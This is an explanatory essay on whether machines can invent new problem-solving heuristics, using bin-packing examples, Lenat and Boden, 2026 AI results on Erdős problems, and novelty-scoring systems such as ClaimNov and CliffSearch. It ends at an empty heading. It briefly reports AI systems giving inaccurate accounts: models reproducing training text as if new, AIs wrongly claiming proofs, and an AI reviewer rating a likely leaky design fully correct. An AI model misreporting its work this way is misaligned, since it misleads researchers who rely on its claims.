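# Can Machines Invent New Problem-Solving Heuristics? The Evidence

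## What a heuristic is and what would make one new

A heuristic is a rule or method that guides the search for a solution without guaranteeing one. A driver who always goes to the nearest remaining address is using a heuristic, and so is a chess player who trades pieces when ahead. Computers use heuristics because, for many practical problems, the known exact methods take far too long on large cases. Since the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to build programs that find heuristics on their own. The early programs modified hand-written rules. Many recent ones use a language model to rewrite code and a scoring program to pick which versions to keep. People disagree about whether any of these programs has produced a heuristic that nobody had before, partly because they use the words "heuristic" and "new" loosely.

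### Compiled hindsight

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist then at Stanford, called heuristics "compiled hindsight" in *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982). He meant rules that would have brought people to where they are now more quickly if they had known them earlier. He was drawing on AM and EURISKO, two programs he had built to make discoveries. Lenat argued that hindsight can help with new cases because the world is mostly continuous. How well an action suits a situation usually changes only a little when the action or the situation changes a little, so what worked once will probably work in similar cases.

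So every heuristic works only on some range of problems. Lenat's example is the advice to draw a diagram when guessing whether a mathematical conjecture is true. This works very well in plane geometry but misleads in real analysis, because people draw smooth curves and the conjecture may cover functions that are not smooth. Transfer, meaning a heuristic's success on problems unlike those that gave rise to it, must therefore be tested separately.

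Lenat also required a heuristic to have an if-part stating its conditions as well as a then-part. He did not count the bare maxim "Compose two operations and study the result" as a heuristic and called it an explosive, because it applies nearly everywhere and sends a search in all directions. It becomes usable with added conditions, such as that the outputs of one operation are often valid inputs to the other and that both operations have already proved valuable.

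### First Fit and Best Fit

Online bin packing illustrates these ideas. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a packer must permanently place each in a bin of fixed capacity before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard heuristics are First Fit, which puts each item into the earliest opened bin with room, and Best Fit, which puts it into the fullest bin with room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin.

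Take bins of capacity 10 and items of size 5, 7, 3 and 5, in that order.

| Item | First Fit | Loads afterwards | Best Fit | Loads afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | bin 1 | 5 | bin 1 | 5 |
| 7 | bin 2 | 5, 7 | bin 2 | 5, 7 |
| 3 | bin 1 | 8, 7 | bin 2 | 5, 10 |
| 5 | bin 3 | 8, 7, 5 | bin 1 | 10, 10 |

First Fit and Best Fit choose differently for the item of size 3, which fits in both open bins. First Fit puts it in bin 1 because that bin is older, leaving gaps of 2 and 3, both too small for the last item, which has size 5. Best Fit puts it in bin 2, filling that bin exactly and leaving a gap of 5 in bin 1 for the last item. The sizes add up to 20, so no packing can use fewer than two bins.

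Best Fit doesn't guarantee the fewest bins, though. Suppose the items are 5, 7, 2, 3 and 3, which also add up to 20. Best Fit puts the 2 with the 7, leaving a gap of 1 that nothing fills, and ends with three bins. First Fit puts the 2 and one 3 with the 5, then the other 3 with the 7, and ends with two.

### Search space, vocabulary, evaluator, abstraction

Before a program can search for packing rules by itself, someone has to decide what a rule can look like. In one simple design, the rule evaluates a formula at each bin in order and puts the item in the first bin where the result is positive, with an empty bin always available at the end of the row. The formula may use the capacity C, the current load F, the item's size S, and a few operations such as addition, subtraction and comparison, which together are called the vocabulary. The search space is the set of all candidates the system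 could in principle produce, which here means every formula the vocabulary allows.

This space includes First Fit, which is the comparison S ≤ C − F, counted as 1 when true and −1 when false, but it does not include Best Fit. When the 3 arrives in the example, Best Fit passes over bin 1, which has a load of 5, because bin 2 is fuller. If the 7 had never come, Best Fit would have put the 3 in bin 1. A formula in this space has the same inputs in both cases (C = 10, F = 5, S = 3) and must give the same answer, so the program cannot find Best Fit however long it runs.

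A small design change adds it to the space. The program now computes the formula for every bin that has room and chooses the bin with the highest result, taking the earliest in a tie. The formula F alone is then Best Fit. The formula C gives every bin the same score, so the program chooses the earliest, which is First Fit. The formula −F is also in the space and is terrible, because an empty bin always scores highest and each item gets its own bin.

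To tell such rules apart, the program needs an evaluator, a procedure that scores a candidate automatically. Here the evaluator packs some lists of items by the rule and counts the bins. On the list 5, 7, 3, 5, Best Fit uses two bins, First Fit three and −F four. On 5, 7, 2, 3, 3, First Fit beats Best Fit, and over both lists they tie at five bins each. The choice of lists therefore determines which rule the search will keep. Quick evaluators of this kind exist only in some fields. Lenat observed that heuristics can form only where a program can gather data, and that the easiest fields are mathematics, programming and games, which people can formalize completely inside the machine.

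An abstraction is a named piece of a solution that can be reused in other problems. In bin packing, a good candidate is C − F − S, the room that would remain in a bin after placing the item. If we call this quantity "slack", Best Fit becomes "choose the bin with the smallest slack that is not negative". A program that assigns computing jobs to processors, each with a fixed time budget, can use slack unchanged.

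### Solutions, heuristics and methods

The packing that puts 5 with 5 and 7 with 3 is a solution to one problem and is no use for any other list. Best Fit is a heuristic, which produces a packing for any list. A program that writes formulas, scores them and keeps the best is a method for finding heuristics. Claims about machine invention can easily confuse these three levels. A program that beats the best known packing of a famous list has found a solution, but it may not lead to a rule that works on other lists. Similarly, a program may find a good new heuristic using a method that its human designers supplied in full.

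In an earlier version of *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) argued that "new heuristics can be developed by using heuristics", because heuristics are a field of knowledge like electronics or travel planning, and rules can guide exploration of it. One of his general rules tells a program to find the component of something complicated that uses the most resources and replace it with several more specialized versions. The rule applies to laboratory procedures, mathematical functions, and heuristics, including itself. He placed another level above heuristics, the representation a program uses to record its knowledge. When a system stops making discoveries at one level, it should spend some time at the level above. In the packing example, a person changed the representation by scoring all the bins instead of accepting or rejecting them one by one.

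### New to the machine and new to the record

Suppose the improved design runs until it produces the formula F, which expresses Best Fit. The rule is new to the machine because nobody supplied it to the program. But computer scientists were already analysing Best Fit in 1971, so the program has rediscovered a rule that is not new to the record. A heuristic is new to the record only if it appears nowhere in the prior art, meaning everything people have already published or used.

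In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew the same distinction for people. She called an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if nobody has ever had it before. She thought P-creativity was what needed explaining, since the process in someone's head is the same whether or not someone else had the idea first. On that view, a rediscovery is evidence of what a method can do, even though it adds nothing to what people already know. The evidence is weaker the more of the answer the designers build in. A program that starts with "slack" in its vocabulary is much closer to Best Fit than one that starts with C, F and S.

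### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden also distinguished three ways a new idea can arise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds things that an accepted set of rules already allows, such as another molecule of a known type. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms, and August Kekulé had to drop that assumption to propose a ring.

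All three have counterparts in bin packing. A rule that applies Best Fit to large items and First Fit to small ones is a combination. Trying different formulas within one design is exploration. Switching to the design that scores all the bins changes the space, so Best Fit, which was impossible before, can be written as a one-letter formula.

Boden conceded that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was not possible before, so somebody has to judge whether a change is fundamental or a mere tweak. She also reported the objection that transformation is only exploration one level up, in a space of rules. She replied that exploration leaves all the initial rules of the space unchanged and transformation does not. That distinction works for a program with a narrow vocabulary, but less well for a search over whole programs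 in an ordinary programming language, where both packing designs are just two programs among others. Every packing rule that a computer can carry out is already in that space, so the search can never leave it. Anyone who reserves the word "invention" for a change of space then has to say what change would count.

Lenat pointed out another reason that judging novelty afterwards is unreliable. Once a discovery exists, people can easily trace it back to ideas they already had, so it begins to look obvious. For example, you can get from divisors to prime numbers in one step, by asking which numbers have unusually few divisors. But someone looking for something new faces a great many possible steps, most of which lead to nothing interesting. So if a critic can break a machine's heuristic down into known parts, that is only weak evidence that it was easy to find.

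Surprisingly, Boden thought combination would be the hardest kind of creativity for computers. Joining stored ideas at random is trivial, she wrote, but getting mostly worthwhile results takes the huge stock of associations an adult builds up over a lifetime, and no program in 2009 had that. Language models have since acquired something like it, which creates a problem that earlier programs did not pose.

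### Why a model's training text makes novelty hard to establish

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues. Its developers take an enormous amount of text, including books, scientific papers, web pages and computer code, and adjust billions of numbers in the program until it predicts well. They then train it further to answer questions and work through problems. When someone asks for a packing rule, the model writes one by predicting a fragment of text at a time.

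Anyone can check what is new to the formula-writing program by reading the short list of things its designers supplied. For a language model, the equivalent is the training text. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, points out that companies curate much of this text privately and that the public has no tools for searching it. Access alone would not settle whether an idea is new, since the text may contain the same idea in another formulation or language. A model may report that it searched and found no earlier source, and the user then declares the result new. Mossel wants anyone who credits a discovery to a model to publish the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself and the full transcript of the exchange. He names IBM's Granite models as an exception to the general secrecy about data.

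His paper is an argument and does not measure how often supposedly new results turn out to be old. Some numbers come from the hundreds of open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which a public website now tracks. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. They classed 13 as addressed, of which five had seemingly novel solutions that the system found autonomously and eight already had answers in the literature. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without any sign of doing so.

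*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives totals from a community wiki that records AI work on the same collection. In roughly 60 entries, the AI worked with little human help and nobody has identified comparable literature. In about 25 more, somebody found comparable literature afterwards. So nearly three in ten results that looked new at the time had a counterpart in print, and that share can only rise as people keep searching. Counterparts can also be in odd places. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Erdős Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

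None of this proves copying. A model may independently work out something already in print, and a correct proof looks the same either way. Failing to find an idea in the literature doesn't prove that the model invented it, either. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions by its model Astra to ten open problems, and Liu reports that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. If they were right, the model did not originate those ideas, even though they were unpublished.

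## Three views on whether machines invent heuristics

A search of the prior art can show that an idea is old, but not whether a machine that joins old ideas in a new way has invented anything. People who follow the field disagree about that. Some think machines already invent, while others think they recombine known ideas inside spaces that people built for them. Several people who have built discovery programs think the answer depends on the vocabulary a program uses to write its candidates.

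Much of the recent argument is about mathematical proofs, because machines had their most striking results there in 2026. A proof solves one problem and is not itself a heuristic. But finding a proof takes heuristics, such as looking for a counterexample when every attempt to prove a statement has failed, so the proofs are relevant to whether machines can find new ways to search.

### Machines already invent

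The case begins with results that experts missed and anyone with the training can check. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 a model at OpenAI disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed power greater than 1. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and each added a personal assessment.

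One of the nine, the number theorist Arul Shankar, concluded that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition". He bases this on how the model worked as well as what it found. Erdős had fixed one number system and used more and more primes in it. The model's proof fixes the primes and changes the number system, moving up a tower of ever larger systems. Shankar calls the first of these changes familiar in some parts of number theory and the second much less common.

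He also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In most of it, the model tries to build a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. It runs quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then develops the decisive one methodically. Shankar reads this as some mixture of good intuition, a taste for constructions and a willingness to try long shots, which we would call good heuristics in a person.

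Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a second case. Liam Price, an amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's framing, which used probability theory, but the model started elsewhere and reached a correct proof in less than a page. The new starting point is closer to a heuristic than the finished proof is, because people can try it on related problems.

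Sceptics reply that a program trained to predict text can only reshuffle what is in the text. The blogger Sean Goedecke answers that people also get new ideas by recombining old ones, mostly without noticing. Another answer is that many of the papers and notes in the training text were new when they were written, so a model that learns to predict them is learning to imitate people who were having new ideas. That training doesn't confine the model to ideas already in the text. This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that models have learned to come up with new ideas, since published papers mostly record finished ideas and leave out the search that led to them.

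### Machines recombine what people built

In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and a co-author sort the machine results of 2026 into two kinds. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Their main example is the Jacobian conjecture, whose counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a great many possibilities. Other results apply known techniques to problems where no expert had thought of using them. They put the unit distance result in this second group, although it is also a counterexample. They argue that an expert in algebraic number theory who had set out to disprove the unit distance conjecture would probably have succeeded, but that no such expert had a reason to try.

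The mathematicians who know the proof best disagree on that last point. Melanie Matchett Wood, writing with Alon and colleagues, thinks a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample in about the time it spent studying the machine's counterexample. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build one and failed. Like Lenat, he warns that a discovery tends to look obvious once it exists.

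By August 2026, Schneier and his co-author had not seen a machine develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. They grant that choosing the right direction and spotting an unexpected connection are forms of creativity, and they expect machines to develop such frameworks, probably soon. François Charton, an engineer at the AI mathematics company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

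Both statements reflect what was known when they were made. In August, Schneier and the co-author could still describe Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an attempt. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with Claude on 20 November. The difficulty of the problems can therefore no longer be used as the dividing line. Whether machines add new concepts or only solve harder problems with the old ones is a separate question.

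Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, give a general reason to expect recombination. People have usually supplied the language for a machine's answers and the standard of success before it starts work. A coding task comes with a programming language and tests, and a theorem prover comes with a formal language and a checker. Machines search very well inside such a frame, but they rarely decide that it is inadequate and needs a new concept. Cao and Yang call this the vocabulary gap. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never encountered mathematics. They think no current system would form the concept of number and keep it for later use.

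Alessandro Della Corte (2026), in *All the math we will not see*, makes a similar argument from history. He imagines Babylon in 600 BC with today's AI technology but only Egyptian and Babylonian mathematics to train it on, and doubts that anyone would expect it to produce Archimedes' results on the equilibrium of paraboloids. He also doubts that many people would expect a model trained in London in 1550 to arrive at set-theoretic forcing, a twentieth-century technique for showing that certain statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Yet people readily believe that a model trained on today's mathematics could take over from there. He thinks they believe this only because they don't know what future mathematics will look like.

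He explains the gap by dividing mathematical work into three ingredients: existing mathematics, stimuli from the outside world, and the mathematician's own internal labour. Gambling, map-making and heat engines were outside stimuli that prompted new mathematics. A language model has far more existing mathematics than any person and almost no contact with the world, so he infers that its internal processes must differ greatly from a mathematician's.

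The thought experiment sets a very high bar, however. No Babylonian scribe would have produced Archimedes' results either, even with a lifetime and every tablet in the city. That took a whole civilization several centuries. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that one model with a fixed library could replace the history of mathematics, but much weaker reason to doubt that the model could invent one useful heuristic. Della Corte himself allows that AI may one day propose new paradigms, and he worries that we would lose the mathematics people would have made instead.

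### It depends on the vocabulary

Lenat had a practical reason to think about vocabularies, because his program AM did well in elementary mathematics but the same approach failed when he applied it to heuristics. In *EURISKO* (1983), he attributed the failure to the programming language, LISP. Small changes to mathematical definitions written in LISP often produced other useful definitions, but small changes to heuristics almost always produced useless results. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown concluded more broadly that the choice of representation is crucial to forming theories.

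The packing rules illustrate their point. In the design that scores every bin, replacing F with C turns Best Fit into First Fit, and even −F is a rule that a program can run and evaluate. If Best Fit is written as processor instructions instead, flipping a random bit will probably make it crash or do nothing sensible. Both versions describe the same heuristic, but a blind search can make progress only with the first.

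Kenneth Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, called this account correct but incomplete. He had rebuilt much of EURISKO at MIT as a program called Cyrano. He noted that multiplication was one small change away from AM's starting point and the operation that lists a number's divisors was five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. He gave more weight to the concepts that AM defined along the way, above all number, because they gave it terms for its next definitions and helped it pick out the interesting ones. He argued that a discovery program has to change its own search space by extending its vocabulary as it runs, and that small changes must stay meaningful after every extension.

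In a second paper with the same main title, Haase (1987) added that the cycle must close, meaning that the program must be able to use each new concept as raw material for the next. Otherwise progress halts. But closing the cycle makes the number of possible concepts grow very quickly. Ten concepts and one operation that joins any two of them in order give 100 new definitions. Feeding these back in gives 110 concepts and 12,100 ordered pairs, and the next round has more than 146 million pairs. A program therefore needs good heuristics to decide which concepts to keep, and those heuristics must still work as the concepts change.

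Researchers work on the same idea today in library learning, which means extracting abstractions from solved problems and adding them to the vocabulary for later ones. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that jointly learns a language of concepts that recur across its tasks and a neural network that guides the search for programs in that language. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) uses a simpler scheme. After solving a puzzle, the system adds the whole winning program to its list of basic operations, so the next search can reach longer programs with the same amount of computation.

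Cao and Yang state exactly when a new term earns its place. Call the term π, and let f run over a family of problems. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to f that a search can find on a fixed budget without the term, L′(f) the length with it, and L(π) the length of the term's own definition. The term must satisfy

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

so that the saving across the whole family exceeds the cost of the definition. It must also bring some problems within the search budget that were out of reach before.

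For example, the quantity "slack" from bin packing, C − F − S, takes five symbols to write out. If only one rule uses it, defining a new symbol for it is a waste, since the definition and one use take six symbols. If two rules use it, the total is seven symbols instead of ten. Suppose also that the search is limited to formulas of at most nine symbols. Slack multiplied by slack takes eleven symbols in the old vocabulary, leaving out brackets, but only three in the new one, so the search can now reach it.

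An evaluator that counts bins would miss this. Best Fit packs every list the same way whether or not its formula mentions slack, so its score is the same, and selecting programs by score does not favor keeping the term. Cao and Yang call the general problem the verifier gap. A new concept may prove useful only in later problems, including some that nobody can yet state. They accept that *DreamCoder* and similar systems already invent concepts in a limited way, with a formal language, a fixed set of tasks and an evaluator that people supply.

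### Recombination in people

If combining known ideas doesn't count as invention, much human work doesn't count either. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas of the unit distance proof, at least in retrospect, to earlier papers by number theorists. But they also list people who had used the same kind of infinite tower of number systems to build codes and sphere packings, and by that standard those people were recombining too. A column from the Mathematical Association of America notes that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, and adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

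So recombination alone doesn't distinguish machines from people. Anyone who uses it as an argument against machines also has to argue that machines recombine more narrowly than people do or add new concepts less often. Cao and Yang cite studies finding that language models' research ideas, unlike people's, cluster heavily around merging existing ideas.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. It uses the shortest set of hints, measured in bits, that would let experts reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the experts then need t units of time to finish, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because experts without the hints could try all 2^k possible sequences of bits. A shared book of hints would give short codes to common ones, such as "look for a counterexample".

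Gowers adds that a surprising hint carries more information than its length suggests. If someone thought the unit distance conjecture had a one in sixteen chance of being false, a hint to look for a counterexample would count as four bits rather than one. He guesses that the whole list of hints for this proof would be fairly short.

A book of generic hints is a book of heuristics. On this measure, a machine that solves a problem using hints already in the book has applied known heuristics well. A new heuristic is a hint that is not in the book, so someone would have to spell it out at length the first time. Nobody has built such a book, and Gowers calls his own estimates wild speculation, but the measure gives people a quantity they could try to estimate instead of arguing over a word.

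### Verified results and new methods

A proof checker settles whether a proof is correct. Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check doesn't identify which of those lines, if any, contain a new idea. Counting bins likewise confirms that a packing uses two bins, but doesn't show how somebody found the packing.

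Gowers says he was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a machine finding a counterexample without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky, though he doesn't say that this is what happened. Wood points out that the result doesn't include all the times an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt, a coauthor of the same paper, notes that the best autonomous results come from running models over whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

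Evidence of a new method has to come from elsewhere, either from the route the machine took, which Shankar examined, or from whether the method transfers to other problems. Gowers cautions that a lot of additional thought may lie behind each step in a chain of thought, so the written route may be incomplete. On transfer, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks Erdős's problems, asks of any AI proof whether it has taught people something new about the problem. He gives this one a qualified yes, because it suggests a usable heuristic, that number theory has more to contribute to such geometric questions than people had suspected. Will Sawin, also one of the nine, examined how the construction might extend to two closely related problems and found serious obstacles in both, so its range may be narrow.

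### Judging a vocabulary before the search

The vocabulary account also has a weakness, because it explains nothing if people call a vocabulary good whenever a search succeeds and bad whenever it stalls. Lenat said AM had a high "hit rate", which suggests a fair test. Before the main search, researchers could make many small changes to candidates that already work, count how many of the results are useful, and then see whether that count predicts success. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because, he said, researchers never did the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed.

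Language models complicate the test because the hit rate depends on how changes are made as well as on the language the heuristics are written in. A program that swaps symbols at random needs a language in which random swaps make sense. A model trained on a great deal of code tends to propose edits that leave a program running and doing something related, so it can search in an ordinary programming language where random mutation would fail. If that is right, training replaces part of the work Lenat did by hand when he designed a new language for heuristics.

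### Where the views part

These disagreements come down to five questions that evidence can address.

- What counts as new? If a fresh combination of published ideas is enough, the unit distance proof qualifies. If only a new concept will do, somebody has to say how big a concept it must be, since "slack" is a concept too.
- Why did the early systems stall? If AM and EURISKO ran out of ways to extend their vocabularies, programs that extend theirs better should keep going for longer. If they had simply used up what Lenat built into them, a better language would only postpone the end.
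- Do programs reuse the abstractions they learn? A library whose entries hardly ever appear in later solutions is just a record of old answers. Frequent reuse on unfamiliar problems would be strong evidence that a machine can build its own vocabulary.
- Does the search or the human setup earn the credit? One can keep the space, the evaluator and the starting program that people designed, and replace the clever search with a crude one. If the results are nearly as good, the designers did most of the inventing.
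- Does recombination run out? Haase's arithmetic shows that the supply of combinations is practically endless, but the valuable ones may still become scarce. If progress slowed and then picked up again only after people supplied a new concept, that would favour those who think machines depend on our ideas. Long, steady progress without such help would count against them.

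## How the novelty of a heuristic can be measured

To check whether a heuristic meets a given definition of "new", researchers can search earlier work, ask judges, withhold from the machine everything produced after some date, compare its choices with those of known methods, try the heuristic on other problems, or wait to see whether other people use it. These tests measure different things, so a heuristic can pass some and fail others.

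Suppose a program packing the same bins of capacity 10 finds a "gap rule", which uses Best Fit but skips any bin where the item would leave a gap of exactly 1. On the list 5, 7, 2, 3, 3, it puts the 2 with the 5 instead of the 7 and ends with two full bins. It also uses two bins on the list 5, 7, 3, 5. The gap rule therefore needs four bins for both lists, while First Fit and Best Fit each need five.

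### Searching the prior art

A prior-art search compares a claimed idea with the closest earlier papers, patents and programs to see whether they already cover it. The search can miss an old idea described in new words, because a search for "gap" won't find a paper about "residual capacity thresholds". The opposite error is also possible, because a strict searcher can find a precedent for some part of almost any idea. The gap rule, for example, contains Best Fit.

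An idea can be new even when all its parts have already been published. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Don Swanson's 1986 work, which linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through their separate connections with blood viscosity. No publication had directly connected fish oil to the syndrome.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClaimNov, a five-step check that assesses each part of an idea separately. ClaimNov judges research proposals rather than heuristics, but a write-up of a new heuristic makes the same sorts of claims.

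1. A language model splits the proposal into one to four claims and labels each as a problem, a methodology, a resource or a result.
2. For each claim, the program retrieves the most similar claims of the same type from a pool of earlier papers.
3. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage).
4. A formula turns the ratings into a novelty score for each claim and for the whole proposal.
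5. A stronger language model reads the matches and passes or fails the proposal. If it fails the proposal, it names the earlier paper.

In the fourth step, each rating becomes a number e between 0 and 1, so that 1 becomes 0, 3 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 1. With the matches sorted from strongest to weakest, the coverage of a claim is

a = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

and its novelty is 1 − a. Suppose the methodology claim for the gap rule has three matches, rated 5, 3 and 1. Its coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/1.75, about 0.71, so its novelty is about 0.29. Suppose also that nothing in the pool covers the result claim, that the rule beats Best Fit, so its novelty is 1. ClaimNov gives results a weight of 0.3 and methodology 0.2, and the weighted average comes to about 0.71. The weights are the designers' assumption about what matters in AI research.

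Liu and colleagues tested ClaimNov on 1,060 proposals of four kinds:

- 400 were disguised copies of 100 papers from a 2026 conference. A language model rewrote each paper in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a different theoretical starting point. A good check should reject the copy when the original is in the pool and pass it when the original is missing. The team dropped 20 copies that had nothing else in their pools.
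- 400 were machine-written ideas that were absent from earlier papers but that researchers went on to publish, at least in part. A good check should pass them.
- 160 came from conference submissions in which a reviewer had disputed one contribution by naming an earlier paper.
- 100 were hybrids, each made by adding one contribution from a known paper to an idea that researchers published later. A good check should pass these too, and name the known paper.

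They ran seven existing checks on the same material, most of them taken from systems that generate research ideas automatically.

| Check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Copies rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected | Hybrids kept (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% | 91 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% | 76 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% | 29 |
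| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% | 18 |
| Retrieval filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% | 0 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% | 2 |
| ARC word filter | 85 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The last two checks reject almost nothing, so they kept every hybrid. The retrieval filter caught every copy because it rejects almost everything. Only CoI-Agent comes close to ClaimNov. The difference between the two on whole proposals is not statistically significant, but ClaimNov did better on partly novel ideas, keeping 91 hybrids to CoI-Agent's 76. A claim-by-claim baseline that the team built for comparison kept 83.

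The team also tried a stricter version of ClaimNov that rejected any proposal with a central claim already in print. It caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 56.8% of the ideas that researchers later published. This suggests that an idea can be new even when one of its main parts is old.

ClaimNov judges novelty better than it identifies the paper an idea was borrowed from. It ranked the borrowed paper first for only 25 of the 100 hybrids, while a plain keyword ranking did so for 74. Each check also used a fixed pool of at most 400 papers, so the experiment did not test the harder task of finding the right paper in the whole literature. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the disguises and the ideas and then judged them, which may have made the judging easier.

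### Testing the novelty scores

Other systems give a paper a novelty score, and there is no answer key to check the scores against. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, avoid the need for one. They keep the paper fixed, change the pool of earlier work that the system compares it with, and check whether the score moves in the right direction. They state three axioms:

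- Redundancy: the score must fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- Relevance: the score must rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- Temporality: the score must fall as the pool moves later in time, because later work has had longer to absorb the idea.

One of the redundancy tests requires a paper to score lower when all its claims appear in a single earlier paper than when they are scattered over many. The benchmark therefore gives some credit for combining known claims, which Liu and Zhai regard as a contribution in itself.

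Liu and Zhai tested ten systems on papers from ten topics in AI research. The simplest systems turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together, and measure the distance from a paper to its neighbours. The best of these gave every paper a lower novelty score when an exact copy was added to the pool of earlier papers. When Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and spread them over different earlier papers, the score fell only 66% of the time. They also collected 197 real disputes in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper. Adding that paper to the pool lowered the same system's score in only a quarter of these cases. No system put four successive periods in the right order for more than 24% of papers.

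A good score from one of these systems is decent evidence that nobody has published a near-copy, but poor evidence that nobody has had the idea. Liu and Zhai point out that even a system that satisfied all three axioms could measure novelty badly, because the axioms are only minimum requirements.

### Human and AI judges

One way to measure novelty is to ask experts to rate it. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR did this in 2022 and 2023, separately from their overall verdict. Liu and Zhai took the papers that reviewers agreed were most and least novel. Accepting the most novel and rejecting the least novel would have matched the conference's actual decision for 93.5% of papers when grouped by technical novelty and 97% when grouped by empirical novelty, so the reviewers may have been rating how good the papers were.

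RAG-Novelty, an automated system that gives a language model the paper and a summary of related work, seemed to agree well with these reviewers, with a correlation of 0.69 on technical novelty. The correlation hardly changed (0.68) when Liu and Zhai replaced the summary with one for a random other paper, and it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers. The system was mostly judging quality from the title and abstract, so a well-written account of the gap rule would probably score well too.

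AI judges' novelty scores may also barely change when the ideas they rate change a lot. In *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) had a system propose scientific laws, aiming for accuracy in some runs and novelty in others. When the system had access to the literature, 51% of the accuracy-seeking laws made predictions that at least one later paper tested, compared with 16% of the novelty-seeking ones. An AI judge's average novelty score rose only from 5.8 out of 10 for the accuracy-seeking laws to 6.1 for the novelty-seeking ones.

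A judge can still be useful inside a search. *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which language-model agents write and combine algorithms. One of its tasks was to find optimizers, the rules that adjust a neural network's weights during training, of which Adam is the standard one. The system made some candidates by combining two earlier ones. A candidate could be paired only if its loss, a measure of prediction error, was better than the median and an AI reviewer accepted it as both correct and original. Other agents repaired or varied the candidates that fell short.

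In one run, a repaired variant of Adam reached a loss of 1.98, compared with Adam's 2.44, but the reviewer scored its originality at three out of five, which ruled it out for pairing. In other runs, where the reviewer had more detailed instructions, it marked down more low-loss candidates as repairs or close relatives of published methods. A search based only on loss would have favoured these candidates. The reviewer did not require a wholly new idea, since some of the surviving candidates combine known techniques.

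These reviewers could not search the literature, so "original" meant unlike whatever the model could recall. The IBM team surveyed the literature afterwards for another task, designing the connections that mix parallel streams of data inside a network. They sorted the results of one run into near-copies of known ideas, known ideas in a new place, and a few stronger candidates. Some designs that the reviewer had accepted as original were classed as known ideas in a new place.

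The reviewer also seems to have missed a more basic problem. It gave full marks for correctness to the best design from another run, which reached a loss of 0.00733 when predicting unseen Shakespeare text one character at a time. That loss means giving the right character a probability of about 99%, and nobody can predict unfamiliar Shakespeare that well. The most likely explanation is a bug that let the network see the characters it was supposed to predict, although Mroueh and colleagues present the design as a discovery.

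### Holding out everything after a date

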